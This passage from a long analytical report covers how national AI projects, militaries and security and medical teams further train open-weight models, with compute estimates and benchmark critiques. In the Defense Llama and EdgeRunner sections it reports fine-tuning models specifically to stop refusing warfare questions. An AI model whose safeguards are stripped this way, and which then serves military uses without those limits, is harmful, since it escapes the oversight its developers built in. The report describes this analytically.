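Almeida and colleagues next tested whether a project could get more out of a small amount of text by having a model rewrite it. They took 10 billion tokens of educational and scientific Portuguese and 10 billion of lower-quality text, and had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrite each document in simple, encyclopedic, technical, and question-and-answer styles. They trained Llama 2 7B on each collection, with and without the rewritten versions, and tested it on 44 Portuguese tasks.

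| Original text | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Educational and scientific | 37.7 | 41.0 |
| Lower quality | 35.2 | 35.8 |

Rewriting helped mainly when the original text was good. Part of the gain may come from variety, because the models without rewritten text were trained on the same 10 billion tokens several times. Rewriting the better text also lowered the general-knowledge score from 48.2 to 44.8, possibly because it distorted some facts. A 1.1-billion-parameter base model did not benefit consistently.

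Almeida and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that supports careful text selection more strongly. Llama 2 7B did better after training on 10 billion tokens of selected educational and scientific text than after training on 100 billion unselected tokens from the same corpus. A national project with a small budget may therefore gain more from filtering its text than from buying more chip time.

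This approach uses foreign weights as the base model and to generate training data. A government that wants to know exactly where its model's knowledge came from would have to examine both uses.

### How much compute the projects used

The table compares five projects. The compute figures use the 6ND rule and cover only each project's own training, not the training of any foreign base model.

| Project | Starting point | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Base score | Final score |
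|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curió (Portuguese) | TinyLlama 1.1B | 120 billion | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 17.4 | 27.1 |
| Tucano (Portuguese) | Random weights, 1.1B | 250 billion | 1.7 × 10²¹ | – | 14.9 |
| Bielik 11B v3 (Polish) | Mistral 7B, enlarged | 1.1 trillion | 7.4 × 10²² | 38.8 | 55.2 |
| SEA-LION (Southeast Asian languages) | Llama, 70B | 200 billion | 8.4 × 10²² | – | – |
| Solar Open 2 (Korean) | Mostly random weights | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | – | – |

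The Polish and Portuguese scores come from different tests, so they are not comparable. The two gains over the base model, 10 and 16 points, include the effects of extra training and better text as well as the new language.

SEA-LION's developers in Singapore trained a large model briefly, using about as much compute as Bielik's developers in Poland, who trained a much smaller model for longer. Upstage used about 13 times as much compute as SEA-LION's developers, mostly because South Korea's rules left it little choice but to train a model almost from scratch.

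### South Korea's rule and the case against Upstage

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched its national foundation model project in June 2025. The project aimed to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, the AI subsidiary of the games company NCSoft. It supplied them with chips and data and planned to reduce the number of teams to two.

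Digital Today reports that the ministry's guidance defined an independent model as one that a domestic team had developed itself, from design through pretraining. A fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify.

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage of breaking this rule. He argued that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage had openly built its earlier SOLAR model from Mistral 7B, but this time it had to show that the new model had not inherited any weights.

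Ko's evidence was the similarity of the two models' normalisation weights, which rescale the hidden state inside each layer. KoreaTechDesk puts their cosine similarity at 96.8 per cent. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity is a poor test for normalisation weights, which are often all positive and close to one another. The lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their entries rise and fall in different places. Their correlation, which is calculated after subtracting each list's average, is −0.5.

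Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, answered the next day at a public briefing. Digital Today reports that he disclosed training logs and checkpoints. He said high similarity is normal between independent models, and that the disputed weights made up only 0.0004 per cent of the model. He also said that Solar Open's tokenizer shared only 41 per cent of its vocabulary with the other model's, whereas tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70 per cent.

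The small share of disputed weights does not prove Kim's suggestion that the rest were different. The logs and checkpoints were better evidence, because they showed the model developing during training. The accuser's side also retreated somewhat, conceding in its analysis, *solar vs glm*, that normalisation weights alone cannot establish whether one model derives from another. *solar vs glm* reports a correlation of about 1.0 for a pair known to be related and 0.02 for an independent model, and recommends methods that compare more of the network.

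The ministry later cleared Upstage and SK Telecom. It said in its briefing, reproduced in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), that their poor crediting of others' work was an ethical shortcoming, not a technical one.

### Why Naver Cloud was out

Naver Cloud's model could process images, video and sound as well as text. It used encoders, separate networks that turn images or sound into numbers a language model can process. Naver stated in its technical report that it took the weights of its video and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen and kept them frozen.

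On 15 January, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for this reason, although its model had passed the benchmark tests. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the evaluation had already ended. Naver accepted the decision and declined to compete again. The ministry also eliminated NC AI, for low scores. LG's team came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

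The licence allowed Naver to use the encoders, but Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung objected to teams "free-riding on someone else's training experience" and wanted each team to do the training itself.

The ministry gave two versions of the rule. Ryu told reporters that a team using an open model should completely reset the weights and rebuild them with its own data. But he also said the problem with Naver's encoders was that Naver had used them without updating their weights. A team that continued pretraining a foreign encoder would break the first version but might satisfy the second. The ministry promised to clarify this by giving different scores for different amounts of a team's own training.

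The second round began before the ministry had set the criteria. Digital Today quotes a participating company that found it hard to plan development without knowing them. By June, the ministry had consulted the industry to avoid another dispute, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?*.

The rule did not stop companies from reusing their own weights. The ministry cared about who had trained the weights, not whether they had all been initialised randomly. Upstage copied 2.3 per cent of Solar Open 2's weights from its previous model and still reached the third round.

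### The later rounds

Motif Technologies, a start-up with a small research team, took the vacant place. In August 2026 its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that this was the best result for any model from outside the United States and China. The ministry eliminated Motif anyway, because benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points and experts and users rated the model lower.

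After Motif raised concerns, the ministry published the total scores. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) lists 70.6 points for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif. Some people had also suspected that a team trained its model to do well on the benchmarks. In a briefing published as Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026), Ryu said that Artificial Analysis had looked for signs of this and found none.

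Naver Cloud has since returned to government work. In September the same ministry chose the company's consortium to develop a domestic cybersecurity model with 256 Nvidia B200 chips, as Seoul Shinmun's *사이버 보안 특화 AI파운데이션 모델 개발에 네이버클라우드 컨소시엄 선정* (2026) reports.

The remaining three teams are competing for two places, which the ministry plans to award in February 2027. A separate programme for frontier models is due to start a month later, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) describes doubts about funding both. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who had found the decision against Naver predictable, now asks whether the first project is still needed. If the frontier programme succeeds, he expects companies and public bodies to use its model instead.

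### What governments want besides a good model

Governments can get some of what they want from a sovereign model by downloading released weights. Lu and colleagues, whose team includes people involved in both SEA-LION and Apertus, write that a government that adapts released weights keeps full control over the adapted model and where it runs. It doesn't have to send citizens' data to a foreign company, and no supplier can switch the model off. After Naver's elimination, Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University similarly argued that what matters is the right to modify and operate a model independently, and that a country with that right need not insist on training from scratch.

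Lu and colleagues note that only training from scratch lets a government decide everything that goes into a model, including the knowledge and values it learns. Further training can change a foreign model's behaviour, but the government still does not know what was in the original developer's data. This matters more for a model that helps to write policy or interpret the law than for one that translates web pages.

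Another concern is whether developers will keep releasing weights. Consensus Drift points out that Meta judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach to Qwen. A country that depends on either company's models would keep the weights it has, but it might have to build its next model on an ageing base, or switch to another developer's weights and repeat the further training.

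Ryu's argument about training experience is harder to answer, because downloading a model doesn't teach a team how to pretrain one. A team that has only adapted other people's models may struggle to start from scratch if releases stop. Engineers learn a good deal from continued pretraining, such as how to filter text and run a large cluster, but they learn less about choosing an architecture or keeping a new model's training stable over trillions of tokens. South Korea's project gave several companies that practice, although nobody has measured how much it improved their skills.

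Training a model from scratch uses compute that could have gone into further training of a released one. Upstage used about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Solar Open 2, less than a fifth of what Moonshot had used to pretrain Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download. With the same compute, Upstage could have trained Kimi K2.5 on another 5.6 trillion tokens, enough for a great deal of Korean text as well as replay. Whether the result would have been better than Solar Open 2 is unknown, because the rule kept such models out of the competition.

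South Korea's best model still scored 47 in November 2026, compared with 60 for China's best and 63 for the best American one. Eom Yeol, the ministry official in charge of AI policy, gave these figures in a speech reported by 안 (2026) in *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*. Eom also showed that a domestic model does not guarantee domestic use, since about 91 per cent of South Koreans who used AI apps in October used ChatGPT.

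Ryu himself thinks that giving each team about 1,000 chips will not close the gap. He told reporters in October that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). He hopes the frontier programme, with private investors matching the public money, can produce a model close to China's best open ones. South Korea can already download those models, so even if the programme succeeds, the case for the spending will rest more on independence and experience than on the model's quality.

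## What have militaries built on released models?

The publicly known military projects used far less additional training than the national-language projects. Most of their developers only fine-tuned a released model, and some military users seem to run released models without training them. The best-known case is ChatBIT, a Chinese military intelligence model built on Meta's Llama.

### ChatBIT

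*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), published in a Chinese defence journal, describes ChatBIT. Three of its six authors work at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The other two belong to institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

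The team wanted a model that could answer questions about open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public material such as news reports and websites. Existing language models invented too many facts to be usable for this. The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records online, fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them, and compared the result with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that a group of mostly American universities had also made by fine-tuning LLaMA.

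ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher than Vicuna on all four measures the team used. BLEU and the three versions of ROUGE count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so they are a poor test of accuracy. If the reference is "The ship entered service in 2012" and the model answers "The ship entered service in 2002", five of the six words match but the answer is wrong. The comparison also favoured ChatBIT, because Vicuna's developers had not trained it specifically on military subjects.

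Press reports made the result sound stronger. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters investigation (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models roughly 90 per cent as capable as "ChatGPT-4". The figure seems to come from *Vicuna* (LMSYS, 2023), the launch announcement for the chatbot of that name. Vicuna's developers had GPT-4 grade answers from Vicuna and ChatGPT to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's. The score therefore doesn't compare Vicuna with GPT-4, and the developers called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The published ChatBIT results include no comparison with GPT-4.

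In *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis, Cheung (2024) calls ChatBIT powerful. His evidence is the same scores and a few sample answers. In one example, ChatBIT correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that Vicuna got wrong. ChatBIT's researchers hoped to extend the model to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions, but Pomfret and Pang found no statement of whether anyone had put it into service.

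### LLaMA or Llama 2?

Reports are inconsistent about which Llama the team used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B, and Cheung also places the base model in the Llama 2 generation, but both give details that fit only the first LLaMA. Pomfret and Pang date the release to February 2023, when Meta published the first LLaMA; Llama 2 came out that July. Cheung cites the February paper and gives a training corpus of 1 trillion tokens, half of what Meta used for Llama 2.

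ChatBIT's base model was almost certainly the first LLaMA, which was more than a year old when the ChatBIT paper appeared in June 2024. Zhang and colleagues call the base "LLaMA-13B", the name and spelling used for the first model. The first Vicuna also started from that model, and according to LMSYS, Vicuna's developers didn't move to Llama 2 until version 1.5 in August 2023.

### How much training ChatBIT received

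Reuters could not establish how much computing power the researchers used, but the size of the dataset allows a rough estimate. If each record averaged 500 tokens, the whole set came to 50 million tokens. By the 6ND rule, one pass through it took

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Pretraining the base model on 1 trillion tokens took 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, about 20,000 times as much as a single pass over the later training data. The number of passes is unknown, but three would reduce the ratio to about 6,700.

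Vicuna's training provides a check on this estimate. Its developers fine-tuned the same base on 70,000 conversations, using eight Nvidia A100 chips for a day at a cost of around $300. That is at most 192 chip hours, about one 700th of the 135,000 that LMSYS lists for LLaMA-13B's pretraining. Fine-tuning can thus take more chip time than the token count suggests, for example because the conversations are longer or the chips are less fully used. Even so, a run like Vicuna's would have taken less than 0.2 per cent of the chip time Meta spent on the base.

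ChatBIT is a case of fine-tuning. It was trained on an estimated 50 million tokens, one two-thousandth of the 100 billion that Ibrahim and colleagues set as the minimum for continued pretraining. The researchers may not have changed the original weights. Pomfret and Pang report that the researchers incorporated their own parameters, and Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper when discussing LoRA, a method Harvey later used for its legal model, which trains small additions to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

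Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the dataset "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what the researchers had achieved. She was right that so little text could add only limited knowledge, but her comparison leaves out the trillion tokens already used to train the model they started from.

### Meta's ban on military use

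Meta's terms prohibited using its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as well as weapons development. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. In another statement, reported in Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), Meta dismissed the alleged role of a single, outdated model as irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

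Meta could do little else, and Cheung calls such licences "paper tigers". ChatBIT became known only because its developers published a paper.

The ban mattered more to American contractors, because Meta could sue them and they wanted to remain its partners. On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies and contractors for national security work. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* calls this a major change in policy and lists 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen. A licence ban can thus let a developer decide which organisations may put its model to military use, provided they obey the licence, but a foreign military can ignore it.

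Several early American uses were ordinary office work. Fortune (2024) reports that Oracle was adapting Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. Lockheed Martin added Llama to a document-processing tool that more than 40,000 of its employees already used, but did not mention any further training.

### Defense Llama

Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, went further and fine-tuned Llama 3 to make Defense Llama. It was working on the model before Meta announced the new policy. It evidently had Meta's agreement, since Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes the model as a collaboration with Meta.

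The main problem was that Llama, which Meta had trained for the general public, refused many questions about warfare that are routine for a military planner. Dan Tadross, who ran Scale AI's work for the federal government, said that an officer in an exercise who got advice from it to seek a diplomatic solution would slam the laptop closed. His team therefore fine-tuned the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. They then used human feedback, with examples based on the intelligence agencies' style guides, to change its tone.

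Scale AI calls the dataset vast but has published neither its size nor the compute used. The evidence of use is stronger for Defense Llama than for ChatBIT. Tadross said that some users in combatant commands, the US military's regional and functional headquarters, already had access, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). He would not name the units or the classified networks. Scale AI has published no test scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much the model improves on Llama 3, beyond answering questions that Llama 3 refuses.

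### EdgeRunner 20B

The best-documented military model is EdgeRunner 20B, from the American company EdgeRunner AI. It runs on a laptop or local server because soldiers may have no network connection and cannot send classified material to a public cloud service. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (*EdgeRunner 20B*, 2025) built it from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose Apache 2.0 licence does not ban military use.

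The team fine-tuned the model on 1.6 million questions and answers that other language models had written from military documents. One model summarised each document, a second used the summary and a passage to write questions and answers, and a third corrected or discarded the poor ones. The final training run made ten passes through the data. The paper doesn't report total compute, but assuming 500 tokens per record, as for ChatBIT, the run processed 8 billion tokens. The base model is a mixture of experts that uses about 3.6 billion parameters per token, so the run took roughly 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 40 times as much as ChatBIT but far below the scale of continued pretraining. The team also did more than 40 other full training runs to search for the best settings.

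FitzGerald and colleagues compared the model with GPT-5, then one of the best models available, on four military tests at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Test | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner better |
| Combat medicine | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

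A tie here means only that the test could not separate the two models, though the company describes this as parity. EdgeRunner's error on cyber operations at medium effort was 39 per cent higher than GPT-5's, which still counted as a tie because the test has only 142 questions. The test of general knowledge is large enough to be informative, and EdgeRunner's error on it at medium effort was about 5 per cent lower than GPT-5's. However, the team created that test with the same kind of process as the training data, so the style of the expected answers may still have favoured EdgeRunner, even though Army officers checked the questions and the team removed close duplicates.

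The paper also gives no scores for the original gpt-oss-20b on the military tests, so it does not show how much the fine-tuning added. Additional training passes seem to have added little. A run with a single pass and slightly different settings had an error 1.6 per cent higher than the final model's on the largest test at medium effort, a difference within the margin of error.

The model kept almost all of its general ability. In 18 comparisons with gpt-oss-20b on public tests, it did significantly worse in only one, on school mathematics at low reasoning effort. The team achieved this with very large batches and a very low learning rate. In one set of runs with smaller batches, the error on general military knowledge more than doubled when the team raised the learning rate tenfold.

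EdgeRunner AI sells a product for running such models, but the paper reports no use in the field. The company planned to study how often its models refuse military requests and to reduce those refusals, as Scale AI had done. It was also experimenting with pretraining on its own large collection of military text, which could eventually lead to a training run much larger than fine-tuning.

### From Llama to DeepSeek and Qwen

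Chinese military projects other than ChatBIT have also used Meta's weights. Cheung describes researchers at two state-owned defence companies, AVIC and NORINCO, who used Llama 2 to simulate electronic warfare and to simulate forces for training. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study by the security company Recorded Future, describes a patent application from China's National University of Defense Technology that names Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B as tools for processing satellite imagery. Meta made Code Llama by continuing to pretrain Llama 2 on code.

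Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's authors, filed a patent application in December 2024 for fine-tuning a model to write Chinese news briefs from English websites. The application mentions Llama alongside Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. Another application, from a NORINCO research institute, proposes using secret as well as public intelligence to fine-tune a model based on the Chinese ChatGLM family. These applications show what the applicants intended to do. Haver thinks the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work, but says it is unclear how extensively the PLA uses it and warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate.

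By 2025, attention had moved to Chinese models. Taiwan News, citing Reuters, reports that about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that NORINCO presented a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek in February 2025. It is unclear what the model does in the vehicle or whether NORINCO trained the model further.

The US House report that discussed Cursor also examined Chinese military purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises notices for DeepSeek at a cyber training facility, DeepSeek or Qwen for medical records, and servers to support development work with both models for a command system. A May 2026 request for comments covered DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi, all of which had to work on an internal network without internet access. Only one of these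 notices, from October 2024, clearly mentions adapting a model, Zhipu's GLM. The committees identified no military use of DeepSeek in a live operation. American licence terms do not apply to any of these models.

Chinese military researchers also use American models that have no released weights. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, many of which describe training smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. In one, researchers from a PLA cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use inside military networks. This is a looser form of distillation than NVIDIA's, because the researchers saw only GPT-3.5's text and not its probabilities for every token. A military can combine this method with a released base model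 to get general ability from one developer and specialised training data from another.

### Modest uses or secret work?

The published military projects are tiny compared with the further training of civilian models. The table's figures for the first two projects are estimates based on an assumed 500 tokens per record.

| Training run | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | 50 million | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
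| EdgeRunner 20B | 8 billion, over ten passes | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Singapore's SEA-LION, 70B | 200 billion | 8.4 × 10²² |

One explanation is that militaries have not needed more than fine-tuning. Most of the documented tasks are summarising reports, searching documents and answering questions, which a good released model already does fairly well. Fine-tuning can cheaply add the specialist knowledge it lacks, give it the right tone and stop it refusing to discuss war. American contractors also chose fine-tuning, even though they had better access to advanced chips than Chinese researchers. The supply of text is another constraint. Haver describes a 2023 article in which researchers at the Academy of Military Science complained that they had too little specialist text to train language models, and that using state secrets for this was difficult.

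The other explanation is that the serious work is secret. Academics and companies with something to sell publish their results, while an intelligence agency that had trained a model on intercepted messages would not. Even Scale AI, which wanted publicity, withheld the size of its dataset and the names of its users. Militaries have therefore done at least what the public record shows, and possibly much more.

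The first explanation fits the known projects better, since their developers describe needs that fine-tuning can meet. But the known projects are weak evidence against a larger secret one, which would be easy to hide. A run like SEA-LION's would take only about 12 days on 256 chips. A military could reach the same number of tokens by mixing its own archives with public text, and no one could tell from a tender for a few dozen servers whether the military had used them to train a model or only to run one.

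## Can further pretraining make an open model a cybersecurity or life-science specialist?

Chinese military researchers complained of having too little specialist text. Security companies and medical researchers have more, because vulnerability records, technical manuals and biomedical papers are public. Several teams have further pretrained released models on such text and reported higher scores than the base models'. The gains in cybersecurity are real but narrow. In medicine, a careful retest found that most of the specialized models did not reliably beat their base models.

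### Assembling the corpus

The networking company Cisco built its security model, Foundation-Sec-8B, from Llama 3.1 8B. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, describe how the team gathered the training text. A crawler started from cybersecurity sites and followed links only from pages that passed a relevance check. The first version of the check looked for any of about 800 security terms, which let through too many irrelevant pages. The team then had one of Google's Gemini models label 26,000 documents and trained a small classifier on the labels. Extracting the text and removing low-quality pages, repeated paragraphs and personal information reduced 4 tebibytes of raw data to 25 gibibytes, or 5.1 billion tokens.

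For *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) started instead from FineWeb, a cleaned web collection of about 15 trillion tokens. They used a classifier to pick out 90 billion tokens on cybersecurity, 0.6 per cent of the collection. They then mixed in educational web pages as replay and removed near-duplicates. To save compute, they trained on only a quarter of the result, 11.7 billion tokens. They added about 0.85 billion tokens from sources they trusted, such as software manuals and public catalogues of security weaknesses. Cisco's team had decided against FineWeb because its filter for English text discards many vulnerability records, which are full of code and abbreviations.

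Cisco's corpus is only 0.03 per cent of the size of the 15-trillion-token dataset that Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B, but most of Meta's data has nothing to do with security. If that data contained the same share of security text as FineWeb, the model had already seen about 90 billion security tokens, and Cisco added nearly 6 per cent. Cisco's corpus probably also contained text that general filters discard, and the team repeated its best documents.

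The choice of training text seems to matter more than the amount. When Suryanto and colleagues trained only on their trusted sources, the average score on nine security tests rose by 3.6 points. Training only on the 11.7 billion tokens of web text raised it by 1.9 points. Using both raised it by 3.8 points, so the trusted sources gave nearly the whole gain with less than a tenth of the tokens.

*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) lists an even smaller corpus, of 126 million words. Another team trained Llama 3.3 70B on it and got the best results then published on three security tests. Models of that size do well on such tests anyway, so it is unclear from these results how much the corpus added.

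These are small runs. By the 6ND rule, Foundation-Sec took about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and RedSage about 6 × 10²⁰. Both use the same training method as continued pretraining, but with far fewer tokens than the 100-billion threshold.

### Where the security gains lie

Suryanto and colleagues built RedSage from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and tested it alongside Cisco's model and the base models of both. The four columns below show the models before post-training.

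| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec | Qwen3-8B | RedSage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine security tests | 75.4 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 84.6 |
| Classifying vulnerabilities | 65.8 | 75.4 | 63.5 | 78.4 |
| Threat-intelligence questions | 61.1 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 71.0 |
| SecBench (broad security knowledge) | 72.8 | 69.9 | 82.8 | 81.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.3 | 63.6 | 78.7 | 77.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.1 | 46.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 |

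The large gains are in classifying vulnerabilities, a test in which the model reads a public record of a software flaw and names the matching type of weakness in a standard catalogue. Foundation-Sec gained 10 points on this test and RedSage gained 15. This test and one from a set about industrial control systems account for 80 per cent of RedSage's average gain across all nine tests. Scores for broad security knowledge either fell or barely changed, probably because the base models already had most of that knowledge.

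Cisco's own tests show a similar pattern. Kassianik and colleagues report gains of 9 points in classifying vulnerabilities and 3.9 points on threat-intelligence questions, no change on one broad security test, and falls of about 1 point on SecBench and 2.4 points on MMLU. The threat-intelligence gain is three times what Suryanto and colleagues measured, so its size depends on the test set-up.

RedSage lost slightly less general knowledge than Foundation-Sec, but its average over six general tests still fell from 70.9 to 69.2, despite the replay and a very low learning rate.

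### From answering questions to doing the work

Real security work differs from an exam. Yang and Karbasi (2026), in *Sec-ACE*, point out that an analyst has to inspect unfamiliar evidence, choose tools and recover when an approach fails. Their benchmark includes defensive tasks in which an AI agent investigates an intrusion or repairs a flaw in a real software project. None of the 28 models they list leads in every task family, so a good score on one kind of work does not guarantee ability in another.

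The published gains of Foundation-Sec and RedSage were measured with questions rather than practical security work. The closest to a practical test was a set of 240 questions that RedSage had to answer in writing, with another language model judging the answers. After post-training, RedSage was correct 7 percentage points more often than Qwen3-8B. All the models did worst on questions about using security tools.

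In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) argue that models such as Foundation-Sec cannot act on their knowledge because nobody trained them to explore a codebase or run commands. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test any of these models. They trained new ones for a single defensive job, finding the files that contain a flaw so that developers can fix it.

Antares starts from IBM's small Granite models, with up to 3 billion parameters, and involves no continued pretraining. The model receives a general description of a type of weakness, runs up to 15 read-only commands and submits a list of files. The team first fine-tuned the models on explanations of security concepts and records of code searches, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for naming the right files.

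The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the named files that are correct) and recall (the share of the flawed files that the model named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If two files contain the flaw and the model names three, one of them correctly, its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.4.

| Model | F1 over 500 tasks |
|---|---|
| Granite, before post-training | near 0 |
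| Antares, 1 billion parameters | 0.209 |
| Antares, 3 billion parameters | 0.223 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 0.186 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 0.221 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 0.229 |

Antares matches GPT-5.5, a far larger general model, on a benchmark for locating code vulnerabilities. Running the whole benchmark cost less than $1 with Antares and about $141 with GPT-5.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco releases Antares, open-weight small models for locating code vulnerabilities* (2026). But Cisco designed both the model and the benchmark, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The 3-billion-parameter Antares model also found only 22 per cent of the flawed files on average.

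The jump from near zero overstates how much the model learned about security. Granite failed largely because it produced unusable output when it had to work through a terminal. GPT-5 scored only 0.048 on the same test, half the score of the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which suggests the benchmark depends heavily on how a model searches and when it gives up. Post-training can supply these habits. It is unknown whether continued pretraining on security text would add anything to them.

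### Medical models against their own bases

Specialist models for medicine appeared earlier. Meditron (2023) is Llama 2, in sizes of 7 and 70 billion parameters, trained further on about 48 billion tokens, mostly research papers and clinical guidelines. Me-LLaMA (2024) also started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 129 billion tokens of biomedical papers, clinical notes and general text. Both teams reported that their models scored higher than Llama 2 on medical questions.

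Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, doubted that such comparisons were fair. Some developers had compared their medical model only with models of a different size or design. Others had fine-tuned their own model on a test's practice questions but had not done the same for the rival model. Many had used one fixed question format for every model, although small format changes can alter a model's score and the best format differs between models. Few had checked whether the differences could be due to chance.

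The researchers therefore compared seven medical language models, including both sizes of Meditron, with the exact models they came from. The procedure had three steps:

1. For each model and test, they tried 11 question formats with 10 sets of worked examples, 110 combinations in all, and kept the one that scored best on a separate set of validation questions. When a medical model came with a recommended format, they kept that and varied only the examples.
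2. They ran both models on the test questions, each with its own best combination.
3. They redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference in accuracy each time. They counted a difference only if the middle 95 per cent of the results did not include zero.

With three worked examples per question, the medical models won 12.1 per cent of the comparisons with their base models, tied 49.8 per cent and lost 38.2 per cent. Only BioMistral-7B consistently beat its base model, and both scored poorly.

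An extended study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), tested ten medical models and added eight tests that use real clinical notes. The medical models did worse on these, winning 26.7 per cent of the comparisons and losing 56.7 per cent. Most of their training text had come from research papers, which read very differently from a doctor's abbreviated notes.

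The most likely explanation is that the base models had already learned most of what the extra text could teach. Their developers did not disclose the pretraining data, which may well have included the same papers.

The extended study partly answers this objection. When the researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on a test's practice questions, the medical models did better on tests of medical knowledge, by 1.6 per cent on average, but still showed no overall gain on clinical notes. The objection also covers several kinds of training. Clinical-Camel was trained on chat conversations, 20,000 papers and some exam questions, and the Med42 models were trained largely on questions and answers. The results are therefore strong evidence against the medical models of the time, but weaker evidence against continued pretraining itself.

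This objection is weaker against Foundation-Sec's main gain. Two teams, each using its own prompts, measured it at 9 and 10 points on a test of 1,000 questions, where chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points. Smaller gains are less certain. RedSage's 4-point gain on MMLU's computer security questions amounts to four more correct answers out of 100. The fields may differ because general web filters tend to keep well-written medical papers but discard vulnerability records, so the base model has more left to learn about vulnerabilities.

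### Science models and the language of cells

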